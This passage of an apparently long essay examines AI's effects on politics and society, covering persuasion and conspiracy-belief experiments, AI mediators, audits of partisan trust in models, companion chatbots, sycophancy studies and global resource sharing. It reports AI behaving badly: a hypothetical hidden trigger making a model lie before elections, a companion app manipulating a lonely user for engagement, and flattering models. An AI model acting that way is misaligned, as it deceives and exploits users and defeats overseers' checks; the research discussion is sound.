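Relief spending won votes for the president's party, which gained about 0.77 percentage points in a county when relief there rose from $1 to $10 a person, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on votes, though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05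 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

They estimated that spending one dollar more per person on preparedness, or $291 million, would have left the country about $4 billion better off. This may be too high, since the $15 return is an average and governments probably fund the best projects first, but even a much smaller return would have justified the money.

The results suggest that voters were responding to help they received personally. Relief spending won votes when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not when it funded debris clearing. Preparedness projects won no votes even when they began and ended within one presidential term, so the problem was not simply that a later president got the credit. Voters also cannot see the floods that a new embankment prevents.

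*Myopic Voters* measures votes rather than opinions. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), which surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, disputes the conclusion that voters care only about relief. When asked which the government should put first, 69 percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. An imaginary governor who raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention gained more than three times as much extra support as one who did the same for relief.

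People's answers about imaginary governors may not match how they vote, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballots. They found 11 disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures had put to voters in general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put to voters in those elections. Eleven measures are too few to show that prevention is especially popular, but it is clearly not unpopular. Voters also learn about the spending by reading the ballot measure. Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters seldom hear about prevention otherwise, because news coverage follows disasters. They cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention.

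If this explanation is right, politicians have poor incentives because voters lack knowledge, and honest advisers could improve both the incentives and the knowledge. A voter could ask what the mayor had done about flooding and learn that a new drain had kept water out of 400 houses. But she would still have to ask, and Shulman himself says in his 80,000 Hours interview that people who follow politics closely often do so for the pleasure of supporting a side.

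### Experiments on correcting beliefs

The best-known evidence that AI can change firmly held beliefs is *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence they had given. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, so someone who started out 80 percent confident ended up about 64 percent confident. The effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

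Later experiments examined why the conversations worked. In *Just the Facts* (2025), the same three researchers found that the effect largely depended on the model being able to use facts and evidence. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human* (2025), Esther Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to a human expert, and the conversations worked about as well for them as for the others. Both results fit Shulman's argument, which depends on people responding to good arguments from a machine.

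Health decisions have proved harder to influence. Neil Sehgal and colleagues ran a trial in 2025 with 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who were hesitant about vaccinating their children against HPV, a virus that causes cancer. Talking to a chatbot for three minutes raised parents' willingness to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with receiving no message. But official health leaflets worked at least as well, and their effect lasted longer. The trial also measured only what parents said they would do.

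A British team led by Lennart Luettgau found in 2025 that people who used chatbots to learn about political issues gained as much accurate knowledge as people who searched the internet. That is reassuring, but it falls short of the transformation Shulman predicts, though the chatbots were much less capable than the advisers he has in mind.

AI can use the same methods to correct false beliefs and to create them. In a study released in January 2026, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about, and it raised belief about as much as it lowered it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories. A persuasive adviser is therefore useful only if people can tell whether it is honest.

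### Groups that use an AI mediator

An adviser can also help people who disagree find a position they can share. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Members of small British groups each wrote an opinion on a public question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them and picked the one likely to be most widely acceptable. The members criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

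The experiments involved more than 5,000 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups ended up less divided. The revised statements also took account of criticism from members in the minority. But the system does not check facts. If everyone in a group wrongly believed that a vaccine caused infertility, it could repeat the mistake in a statement they all liked.

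Bowling Green, Kentucky, used AI on a larger scale in early 2025 to help plan the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 residents proposed ideas online and cast more than a million votes on them, and a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted and summarised the results. More than 2,300 proposals had the support of at least 80 percent of those who voted on them. This is an inexpensive way for officials to learn what people agree on. Officials do not have to act on the results, though, and the residents did not have to settle a question as divisive as whether to close schools in a pandemic.

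### Conflicting interests and unwelcome advice

Wiblin objected that politics is about power as well as understanding. Before the 2020 election, Democrats had less reason than Trump to want a quick vaccine, so they might have asked their own advisers how to delay it. Shulman replied that many people, including the party's own supporters, would find such sabotage horrifying. It would also help the Democrats only if voters blamed the wrong party, which honest advisers would make less likely.

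This is a good answer about sabotage, but people can also want different things for respectable reasons. Closing schools protected some older teachers and grandparents but harmed children's education. Suppose everyone accepted a forecast that another month of closure would prevent 200 deaths in a state and set its pupils back by several weeks. Parents and pensioners could still disagree about whether to keep schools closed, and whichever group had more influence over the government might get its way.

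Honest AI advice would narrow such disputes. Shulman describes questions on which the evidence supports a probability of 70 percent, but one side acts as if it were 100 percent and the other as if it were zero. If both sides accepted the 70 percent estimate, they could argue about their values rather than the probability.

Another objection is that people reject sources that tell them what they do not want to hear. Shulman answers that leaders can use models their own allies have built or audited, and so act on good advice before the public trusts it. For the public, he hopes that conservatives would hear unwelcome truths from Grok, Elon Musk's model, and progressives would hear them from ChatGPT.

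Trump's experience shows that a trusted messenger can persuade some people even while others reject the message. When he recommended vaccination at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of the crowd booed. But Bradley Larsen and colleagues then ran a short online advertisement, with clips of him endorsing the vaccine, in about 1,000 randomly chosen American counties. They estimated in *Counter-Stereotypical Messaging and Partisan Cues* (2023) that the advertisement led to roughly 104,000 additional vaccinations, at a cost of about a dollar each.

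In *@Grok Is This True?* (2025), Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and Rand analysed more than 1.6 million fact-checking requests that users of the social network X made to Grok and a rival, Perplexity. Both systems were more likely to rate posts by Republicans as inaccurate than posts by Democrats, which is the sort of agreement Shulman hopes for. In a separate experiment, the verdicts made people's beliefs more accurate. But when participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines, so whether people see a model as independent can depend on their party.

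A company can also train its model to favour the company or its owner. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own opinions before answering questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Solving alignment would not prevent this, since the model would be obeying its operator. As a remedy, Shulman wants independent watchdogs to test the main models for honesty and bias, and suggests that governments could refuse to buy models that fail.

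### What a partisan voter would need

If an AI adviser tells a Republican in Ohio that a vaccine is safe, she may distrust it because she suspects that the AI company's staff are mostly Democrats. Tests on ordinary questions would not reassure her, because a dishonest model could answer those correctly and still lie about the vaccine.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman proposes that computer scientists on the left and the right each take a model trained to predict events accurately. They would use interpretability to find how the model represents what is true, rather than what it has learned to output, and read its answer from that representation. If rival teams kept getting the same answer, a voter who understood none of the technical work could still see that the teams agreed. He compares this to scientists of every religion reaching the same conclusions about dinosaurs.

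The models' agreement is much weaker evidence if they learned from the same text, because they could all repeat the same mistakes, as voters who read the same news do. Interpretability would have to let the teams trace where an answer came from, as well as show that the answer was honest.

The inspectors must also rule out a hidden trigger, such as a phrase that makes the model lie only in the week before an election. Shulman says this is very difficult today, even for governments examining ordinary commercial software. Seeing all the training data would help but would not be enough, since people have deliberately slipped flaws into open-source programs. If a company refuses to let her party's experts inspect the model, they might still use a weaker model to question it and check its answers for contradictions.

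Even a model that never states a falsehood can mislead a reader by describing every rare side effect of a vaccine and leaving out the deaths it prevented. Shulman suggests that researchers test for this by showing a model's answer to a sample of readers and then asking them questions with known answers, such as how many vaccinated people went to hospital. If the readers' estimates are less accurate than before they read the model's answer, it was misleading.

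An honest model can still be wrong, so she would also want to see its record. That record will be long for questions such as which of a million workers will change jobs, but very short for pandemics. Researchers can test a model on events after its training data ends, but they have only one history to test it on. She would have to assume that good judgement about smaller matters carries over to a new virus.

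She will not do this work herself, so she depends on inspectors her party chose and on party leaders to report the inspectors' findings honestly. In November 2020 Georgia recounted about five million presidential ballots by hand, under a Republican secretary of state, and confirmed that Joe Biden had won the state. Most Republicans nationally still told pollsters that his election was not legitimate, as Trump kept insisting. Shulman's argument requires only that enough partisans, not most, accept an audit to decide a close election.

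## AI companions and persuasion: people whose wants are shaped by obedient machines

Honest advisers can help people get what they want, but AI can also change what people want. If a company or government tells it to, a chatbot that can talk people out of conspiracy theories can also give them new desires. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's 2024 review feared that obedient machines might corrupt people's values in this way.

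### Why manipulation may be easier than defence

A company can use trial and error to train an AI system to persuade people, because it can measure success. The system holds millions of conversations, the company records whether each customer bought the product or stayed online, and the training reinforces whatever worked, even if nobody understands why.

Sound judgement is much harder to train because it has no such score. A programmer can test code by running it, but no similar test can show whether someone was right to change religion or leave a marriage. The commenter thought a defender would first have to understand what makes philosophical reasoning correct, which nobody yet does.

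Manipulation can also work without arguments, because falling in love can change what people care about more than any debate can. The commenter thought developers could easily train AI characters to make people fall in love with them, but could not see how to train an AI system to protect people from this. Many people might not want the protection.

Carl Shulman would probably answer that honest AI advisers would warn everyone early enough for legislators to act. The commenter anticipated this and doubted that legislators would care enough. Developers might also find it easier to build a manipulative AI than an adviser that was both honest and convincing to politicians. And AI might not understand long-term consequences well enough to help write good laws in time.

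The argument is weaker where people can recognise the harm afterwards. Researchers could ask customers a year later whether they regretted the time or money they spent, and developers could train AI systems on the answers. But an app that learns from each day's use would have learned from 365 days of it before the first answers arrived.

### An app that does what its company wants

Suppose a company runs a companion app, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, and tells it to maximise the hours people spend talking to it. The app learns that Tom, who lives alone, stays for another half hour if it asks about his late wife just as he says goodnight. It never lies to him. The company's engineers can find this habit by inspecting the model, but they leave it in because it makes money.

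The app is aligned with the company that operates it, but not with Tom. If "aligned" meant aligned with the user, solving alignment would rule out this example and much of the commenter's argument. Here it means aligned with the operator, so solving alignment only guarantees that the company gets the hours it asked for.

Making Tom the operator would help, but he might still ask for things he later regretted. Friends, teachers and spouses change what people want all the time, so a desire isn't corrupt just because someone else caused it. The test is whether Tom would approve of the change if he knew how the app worked and what the company had told it to do. His answer would be more trustworthy after a month without the app than during a conversation with it.

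### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders raised agreement relative to a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI raised it.

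| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then trained with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved slightly, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

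AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Groups that made more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell which partners were making things up.

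Honesty would be only a partial defence. An AI system that has to tell the truth would struggle to promote a conspiracy theory because few facts support one. But on an ordinary policy question, such as whether to raise a tax, each side has enough facts to fill a conversation, and an honest system could leave out those that didn't suit its operator.

AI also increased donations more than human canvassers did in another experiment, where participants could keep a £1 bonus or give some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21.

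These effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants received a new bonus, those who had talked about the charity gave no more than others.

So one conversation with a stranger is unlikely to remake anyone's values, and a campaign would struggle to get most voters to talk to a chatbot for 14 minutes without paying them. But a companion app already has its users' attention every evening, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

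### Companions and loneliness

In the shortest trial of companion chatbots, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who used a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session, and the relief was greater than they had expected. But loneliness also fell over the week in the comparison group, so the chatbot can't account for all of the improvement.

Longer trials have found less benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chatbot use with three weeks of word games and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. After one week and after two, the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others, though one would expect a weaker desire if the chatbot were replacing people.

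In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent the most time on it ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than the others, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, and four of its 11 authors were OpenAI employees.

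Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to testing the commenter's fear. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it do more or less to befriend users, for instance by claiming to have feelings and showing interest in their lives. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk briefly with one of five versions, from very cold to very warm, every weekday for four weeks.

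In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points. Yet people who used the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having AI companions in future, by about 6 points on each measure. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who used the cold versions.

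Across all the versions, 23 percent of participants grew more attached to the AI while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues compare to the early signs of dependency. Warm conversations about personal matters produced roughly one more such case per 11 people than cold conversations about politics. This is worrying after only five to ten minutes a day, though the typical participant showed no measurable harm. The trial also provides little evidence about people who are already isolated or ill, who may be at greater risk.

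Kirk and colleagues adjusted the model's warmth using a method from interpretability research. On their scale, 0 is the unmodified model and 1 is the warmest version, and people became most attached at around 0.5. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.3. Better interpretability would let a company find the most profitable level of warmth more precisely. It would also let a regulator measure the warmth and order the company to reduce it.

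### Flattery that people prefer

Companies can make models manipulative without intending to. They often train models on ratings that people give after a single conversation, which is when Kirk's participants found warmth most appealing. People also tend to rate models highly for agreeing with them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

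In a further experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version were about 25 percent more convinced that they were right and 10 percent less willing to make amends than those who got a more critical one, though the experiment did not track whether they later apologised. People also trusted the flattering version more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that gives customers what they like would therefore tend to choose the version that leaves them worse at judging their own behaviour.

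### People and regimes that fix their own beliefs

Some people might choose this deliberately. In the second part of his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman says that few would buy a service that promised to lie to them. Even the Soviet newspaper Pravda was named after the Russian word for truth. But someone who is certain of their religion might notice that honest AI weakens other people's faith and ask a companion to help preserve their own. The companion would filter their news, provide support and supply arguments. It might first get them to stop thinking about how they had set it up. Technologies that act directly on the brain might later let people make a belief permanent.

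AI would also make fringe beliefs easier to sustain. Very few scientists will argue that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, so people who believe this have little convincing material. AI could produce as much as they wanted, all of it polished and consistent.

Shulman worries more about governments. Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet Union although he thought much of the system was terrible, and he was unwilling to hold it together by force. A ruling party that used AI to maximise its members' loyalty scores might never produce another Gorbachev, because the AI would have shaped its future leaders too. In Iran, clerics might notice that some AI systems strengthen faith and others weaken it. They might then require the kind that strengthens faith, use it themselves and compete to appear the most devout. This would lock in the regime's beliefs, making them nearly impossible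 to change.

Shulman still expects AI to greatly improve public understanding on balance, and he expects people to largely agree on questions that have factual answers. Wiblin is also hopeful, because most people he knows would hate to shut out contrary evidence. He thinks a free society could survive some extremists who shut it out, since they would disagree with one another, whereas a government could radicalise a whole population at once.

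When Wiblin asked how to prevent this, Shulman suggested publishing research on how such systems delude the people who run them, so that dictators would at least not delude themselves by accident. Companies could also refuse to supply powerful models to regimes such as North Korea's, but that would not work if equally capable models were free to download.

Shulman is optimistic mainly about facts, and the commenter was worried about values, so both could be right. Everyone might come to agree on the age of the Earth and the safety of vaccines while companies shaped whom they loved and what they wanted to do with their lives.

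### Disclosure, limits and bans

Telling people that they are talking to a machine is easy, and in 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring it, according to Associated Press' *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media* (2026). Disclosure probably does little to prevent manipulation. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a flattering reply came from a person and others that it came from AI, and the reply affected both groups about equally.

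A more useful notice would tell Tom what the company has instructed the app to maximise. If interpretability were solved, an inspector could confirm that the notice was true. Tom might still talk to the app, but he would know why it asks about his wife at bedtime.

California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, a law on companion chatbots for children. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI. The company publicly supported the bill, according to the L.A. Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

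The law limits children by default to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. It turns off notifications and, for most children, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings, as National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains. Companies must assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it and have a plan for responding to children who may harm themselves. They must establish each user's age or give everyone the children's protections.

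Nobody can yet measure the law's effect. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws*, its duties start in July 2027 and independent audits in January 2029, and companies are expected to challenge many of California's new rules before they take effect. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the default settings. Its participants became attached with far less than an hour of use a day, and giving the model a memory of past conversations made little difference. The participants were adults, so children may respond differently, but limiting how hard a chatbot may try to befriend a child might achieve more than limiting time.

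China's rules also cover adults. A draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 told companies not to try to addict users or replace their human relationships. Companies would have to remind users to take a break after two hours and have a human take over the conversation if someone talked of suicide. The final rules took effect in July 2026, too recently for good evidence on whether users are better off. Chinese officials also control what chatbots may say about politics, so the rules protect users from companies but not from the government, the operator that worries Shulman most.

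Bans are easier to justify for children than for adults. California will prohibit the sale of toys with companion chatbots until 2031. But in 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept all chatbots from under-18s unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations. Banning companion chatbots for adults would take companionship away from people like Tom, who may have little other company in the evenings, and the trials have not found enough harm to the average user to justify that.

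For political persuasion, governments could require chatbots to write as briefly and slowly as people do, since that restriction removed AI's advantage over the coached debaters. But the rule would also hamper honest AI advisers, which are useful because they can explain a great deal quickly. The rule would make more sense if it applied only to chatbots that campaigns and advertisers send to people who did not ask for them.

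### An assistant that works for the user

People could also have AI systems of their own. If alignment were solved, Tom could buy an assistant that answered only to him and let it read his conversations with the companion. It could tell him that the app had mentioned his wife on 19 of the last 20 nights, always after he said goodnight, and that he had then stayed for half an hour. People can resist many tricks once someone points them out, which is a good reply to the commenter's claim that defence requires understanding correct reasoning.

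The assistant would work only if Tom wanted to hear its warnings. If he found them annoying, he could tell it to stop, and an obedient assistant would. Companies that sell assistants would also be tempted to make them flatter customers, as Cheng and colleagues describe, because customers tend to prefer assistants that do.

Tom could protect himself by setting a limit in advance. In Britain, gamblers can sign up to GAMSTOP, which shuts them out of all licensed online betting sites for at least six months, and they cannot cancel early. A similar scheme for companion apps would let Tom set a limit that he could not undo later when he felt lonely. It would not help people who never want a limit, including the believer who asks a companion to protect their faith.

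The market may also help. Kirk's participants gradually came to like the cold versions more, and rated them just as helpful as the warm ones. A company that measured satisfaction after a month instead of after one conversation might build a product that encourages less attachment, even without a law.

### Rich but not needed

People might also be worse off, even without manipulation, because nobody needs them. In Shulman's future, they would be like both lottery winners and people who have lost their jobs, two groups that researchers have studied.

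A famous 1978 study by Philip Brickman and two colleagues found that lottery winners were not significantly happier than their neighbours, but it included only 22 winners. For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed thousands of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They found that large prizes made people lastingly more satisfied with their lives but had smaller effects on happiness and mental health.

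But most lottery winners keep working. An earlier study of Swedish winners by Cesarini, Lindqvist and others found that their yearly earnings fell by only about 1.1 percent of the prize, or roughly $1,100 a year for someone who won $100,000. Lottery studies therefore show that money is good for people who can still find work, but they provide little evidence about people who can't.

Losing a job hurts people much more than the lost pay can explain. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann's *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998) followed German men and found that lost income accounted for only a small part of the fall in their life satisfaction. When the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, residents had far more free time but borrowed only about half as many library books as before.

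Some of this unhappiness may come from failing to do what others expect. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they reached retirement, although they had no more work than before. They were no longer expected to have a job. If machines did all the work, everyone would be in the same position as these retirees, and this part of the unhappiness might largely disappear.

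The closest test of money without work comes from refugee camps in Bangladesh. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to receive paid work, the same amount of money without work, or neither. Work improved well-being substantially more than money alone, and 66 percent of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. But the refugees had very little else to do, whereas rich people in a free country could travel, study or start a theatre company.

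People could also be needed for reasons other than producing things. A girl who wants her grandfather to watch her play football wants him there even if another spectator would know more about the game. If machines did all the paid work, he would have more time to go. He would lose this role only if she came to prefer an AI companion that never missed a match and always told her she had played well.

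## People and minds outside the electorate

American companies build most of the leading AI systems, but only about 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States. A nurse in Nairobi may lose her job to a model trained in Texas, and American politicians don't need her vote. If AI systems come to have interests, American decisions will affect those systems even more than they affect the nurse, and the systems cannot vote in any country.

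### What the Netherlands could ask for

Carl Shulman gives the Netherlands as an example of a country in this position. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on chips. The most advanced AI chips depend on these machines. The Dutch government has also supported American efforts to keep the machines out of China. Yet Dutch voters have no say over the American companies that train AI on those chips.

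In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman advises Dutch politicians to ask for something in return now. They could seek a treaty in which the United States promises not to use a lead in AI to claim the oceans and space or manipulate other countries' elections. They could also ask to station Dutch staff in American data centres, and build enough AI expertise at home for those staff to understand what they see.

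Wiblin doubted that this would work, because the Americans could inspect a model together with the Dutch and then quietly run a different one. Shulman replied that a capable model could report attempts to steal or reprogram it. He also wants the inspectors involved from the beginning. Since hidden flaws are hard to find in finished software, partners may need to write an AI system's code and check its training data together. If that failed, they could share the training recipe and each train their own copy. The Dutch would then have a model they could trust, but more states would have a technology that could help make weapons of mass destruction.

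If interpretability were solved, the Dutch would not need the last resort, provided the Americans kept letting the inspectors in. The Dutch can press for that access today because the United States needs them, but the need may not last. ASML's machines run for many years, so factories that already own them could keep operating after a halt in sales, though they would still need ASML's parts and engineers. Once AI could do the work of the best engineers, however, the Americans could try to make the parts themselves, and eventually the machines. ASML already develops the light sources in San Diego, which would give the Americans a start.

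The Dutch are therefore much like a skilled worker whose employer is building a replacement. They have to bargain early for benefits that will mostly arrive after their leverage has gone, so an asset they can hold, such as a working copy of the model, is worth more to them than a promise. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could try the same approach because they also supply parts of the chip industry, but Kenya has nothing comparable to withhold.

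### Oceans, space and heat

Countries without leverage would do better if governments agreed in advance how to divide resources that nobody yet owns. Shulman says that the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much energy as the Earth can use, so even a small national share would end poverty. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write that without an agreement, a country that reached those resources first could peacefully outgrow all the others and then be able to coerce them easily.

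Existing law is a weak barrier. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but a 2015 US law lets American companies own whatever they mine there. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats deep-sea minerals as the common heritage of mankind and puts an international authority in charge of them. The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 Donald Trump told officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law. Shulman wants treaties to rule out this kind of move on a larger scale.

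On Earth, he expects heat to become the scarce resource. Machines turn the energy they use into heat, and the planet can radiate only so much of it into space before it becomes too hot to live on. Quotas for releasing heat would then be valuable, and governments might distribute them by population, past economic contribution, or a mix of the two.

Quotas based on population would help crowded countries. An Australian has more than a thousand times as much land as a Singaporean, but the two would get equal quotas. A poor country could rent its quota to foreign robot companies and live on the income. But each country's share would depend heavily on the formula. Quotas based on population would give India about 18 percent of the total and the United States 4 percent, while quotas based on current output would give India about 4 percent and the United States 26 percent.

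Carbon dioxide raises a similar problem. Governments have negotiated over it for more than thirty years and have never agreed to equal emission rights per person. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target. A leading AI power would have at least as much reason to insist on a formula that suited it.

Emigration could protect people who get no share. Shulman argues that a dictator whose machines do the work loses little by letting people leave, so other countries could bargain for their release. The Berlin Wall is some evidence for this, since East Germany built it in 1961 largely because it was losing workers it needed, and a machine economy would remove that motive.

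Full automation would also remove a motive for letting people in. Immigrants now work and pay taxes, but a newcomer would then add nothing to output and would claim a share of the dividend. If immigration raised a country's population by 10 percent, an equal payout of $1.5 million per person would fall to about $1.36 million. Voters could easily afford that, but they could refuse, or admit foreigners without a share, as Qatar does with its migrant workers. The United States set its refugee limit for the 2026 fiscal year at 7,500, down from 125,000 the year before.

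### Foreign aid

Foreign aid is the most direct evidence of what voters will share with people who cannot vote in their elections. In 1970 the United Nations set rich countries a goal of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) reports that 34 donors, nearly all of them rich democracies, gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26 percent of national income. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met the goal. Rich countries spend around 21 percent of their output, about 80 times as large a share, on pensions, health care and other social programmes at home.

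Even small shares have done much good. The US government credits PEPFAR, its programme against AIDS abroad, with saving about 25 million lives since 2003. But donors can withdraw aid quickly. Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, total aid fell 23.1 percent in 2025, the largest drop on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 percent and accounted for three-quarters of the drop, although 26 of the 34 donors gave less. A recession does not explain the drop, since the OECD puts economic growth that year at 1.7 percent.

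Donors also favour recipients who matter to their own security. Counting money from the European Union's institutions, they gave Ukraine $44.9 billion in 2025 and all the least developed countries together $28.1 billion. They spent another $23 billion on refugees within their own borders.

In April 2026 the OECD expected aid to fall by a further 5.8 percent that year. *ODA set to further fall, hitting lowest level since 2014, says OECD* (Raja, 2026) reports that by June the OECD expected a 6.9 percent fall, with sub-Saharan Africa and the poorest countries again losing aid. Devpolicy Blog's *The confederacy of cutters* treats the April forecast as a best case and projects total aid of $150 billion for 2026 and $139 billion for 2027.

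Shulman's arithmetic is more encouraging. If the donors' economies grew a hundredfold and they still gave 0.26 percent, aid would come to about $17 trillion a year. Divided among the roughly seven billion people outside the donor countries, that is about $2,500 each, more than twice the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. Donors could therefore end extreme poverty without giving a larger share than they do today. But if a donor country shared out 30 percent of its output among its own citizens, each would receive about 600 times as much.

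The calculation assumes that donors keep giving the same share of their income as they grow richer. In the early 1960s, when they were far poorer, they gave more than 0.5 percent. Growth has since raised the amount of aid, but not the share of income that donors give.

### COVAX

COVID-19 vaccines are a closer parallel to advanced AI, because they were scarce at first and voters at home wanted them too. In 2020 the World Health Organization and two vaccine alliances, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX to buy doses for the whole world. Rich countries could buy through it, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer ones. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to vaccinate the most vulnerable fifth of the population in each participating country.

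Rich governments gave COVAX money but also signed their own contracts with manufacturers, which put them ahead of COVAX in the queue for doses. Canada secured rights to up to 400 million doses for 38 million people, and also took some from COVAX. India, a poor democracy, put its own voters first too. Its Serum Institute was supposed to be COVAX's main supplier, but in spring 2021 India held back exports because its own people needed the doses during a severe wave of infections.

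COVAX delivered its billionth dose only in January 2022. By then about three-quarters of people in rich countries had received at least one dose, compared with about a tenth in the poorest. In November 2021 the head of the World Health Organization said that six times as many boosters were being given worldwide each day as first doses in poor countries. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination* (2022) that vaccines would have prevented 45 percent more deaths in low-income countries if each had met COVAX's target of vaccinating 20 percent of its people by the end of 2021.

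Sharing doses sooner would probably have paid for itself. In May 2021 Ruchir Agarwal and Gita Gopinath of the International Monetary Fund proposed spending $50 billion to end the pandemic faster. They estimated that the world economy would gain $9 trillion by 2025, with about 40 percent going to rich countries. Governments were still slow to act. A minister who sent doses abroad in early 2021 would have had to explain it to voters who were waiting for their own.

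Countries shared vaccines easily once they had enough for everyone at home. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, COVAX had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories, and Gavi estimates that it prevented 2.7 million deaths in the poorer ones. Shulman's mature economy would resemble this later period. The danger for foreigners comes in the years before, when computing power is scarce and the leading countries are deciding who will own the rest.

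### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues, proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits for the benefit of humanity. A company could sign before it knows whether it will earn such profits. The payment would depend on how large the company's profits were relative to world output. The table applies the paper's illustrative rates to a world output of $100 trillion.

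| Annual profit | Share of this slice given away |
|---|---|
| First $100 billion | 0% |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 1% |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 20% |
| Above $10 trillion | 50% |

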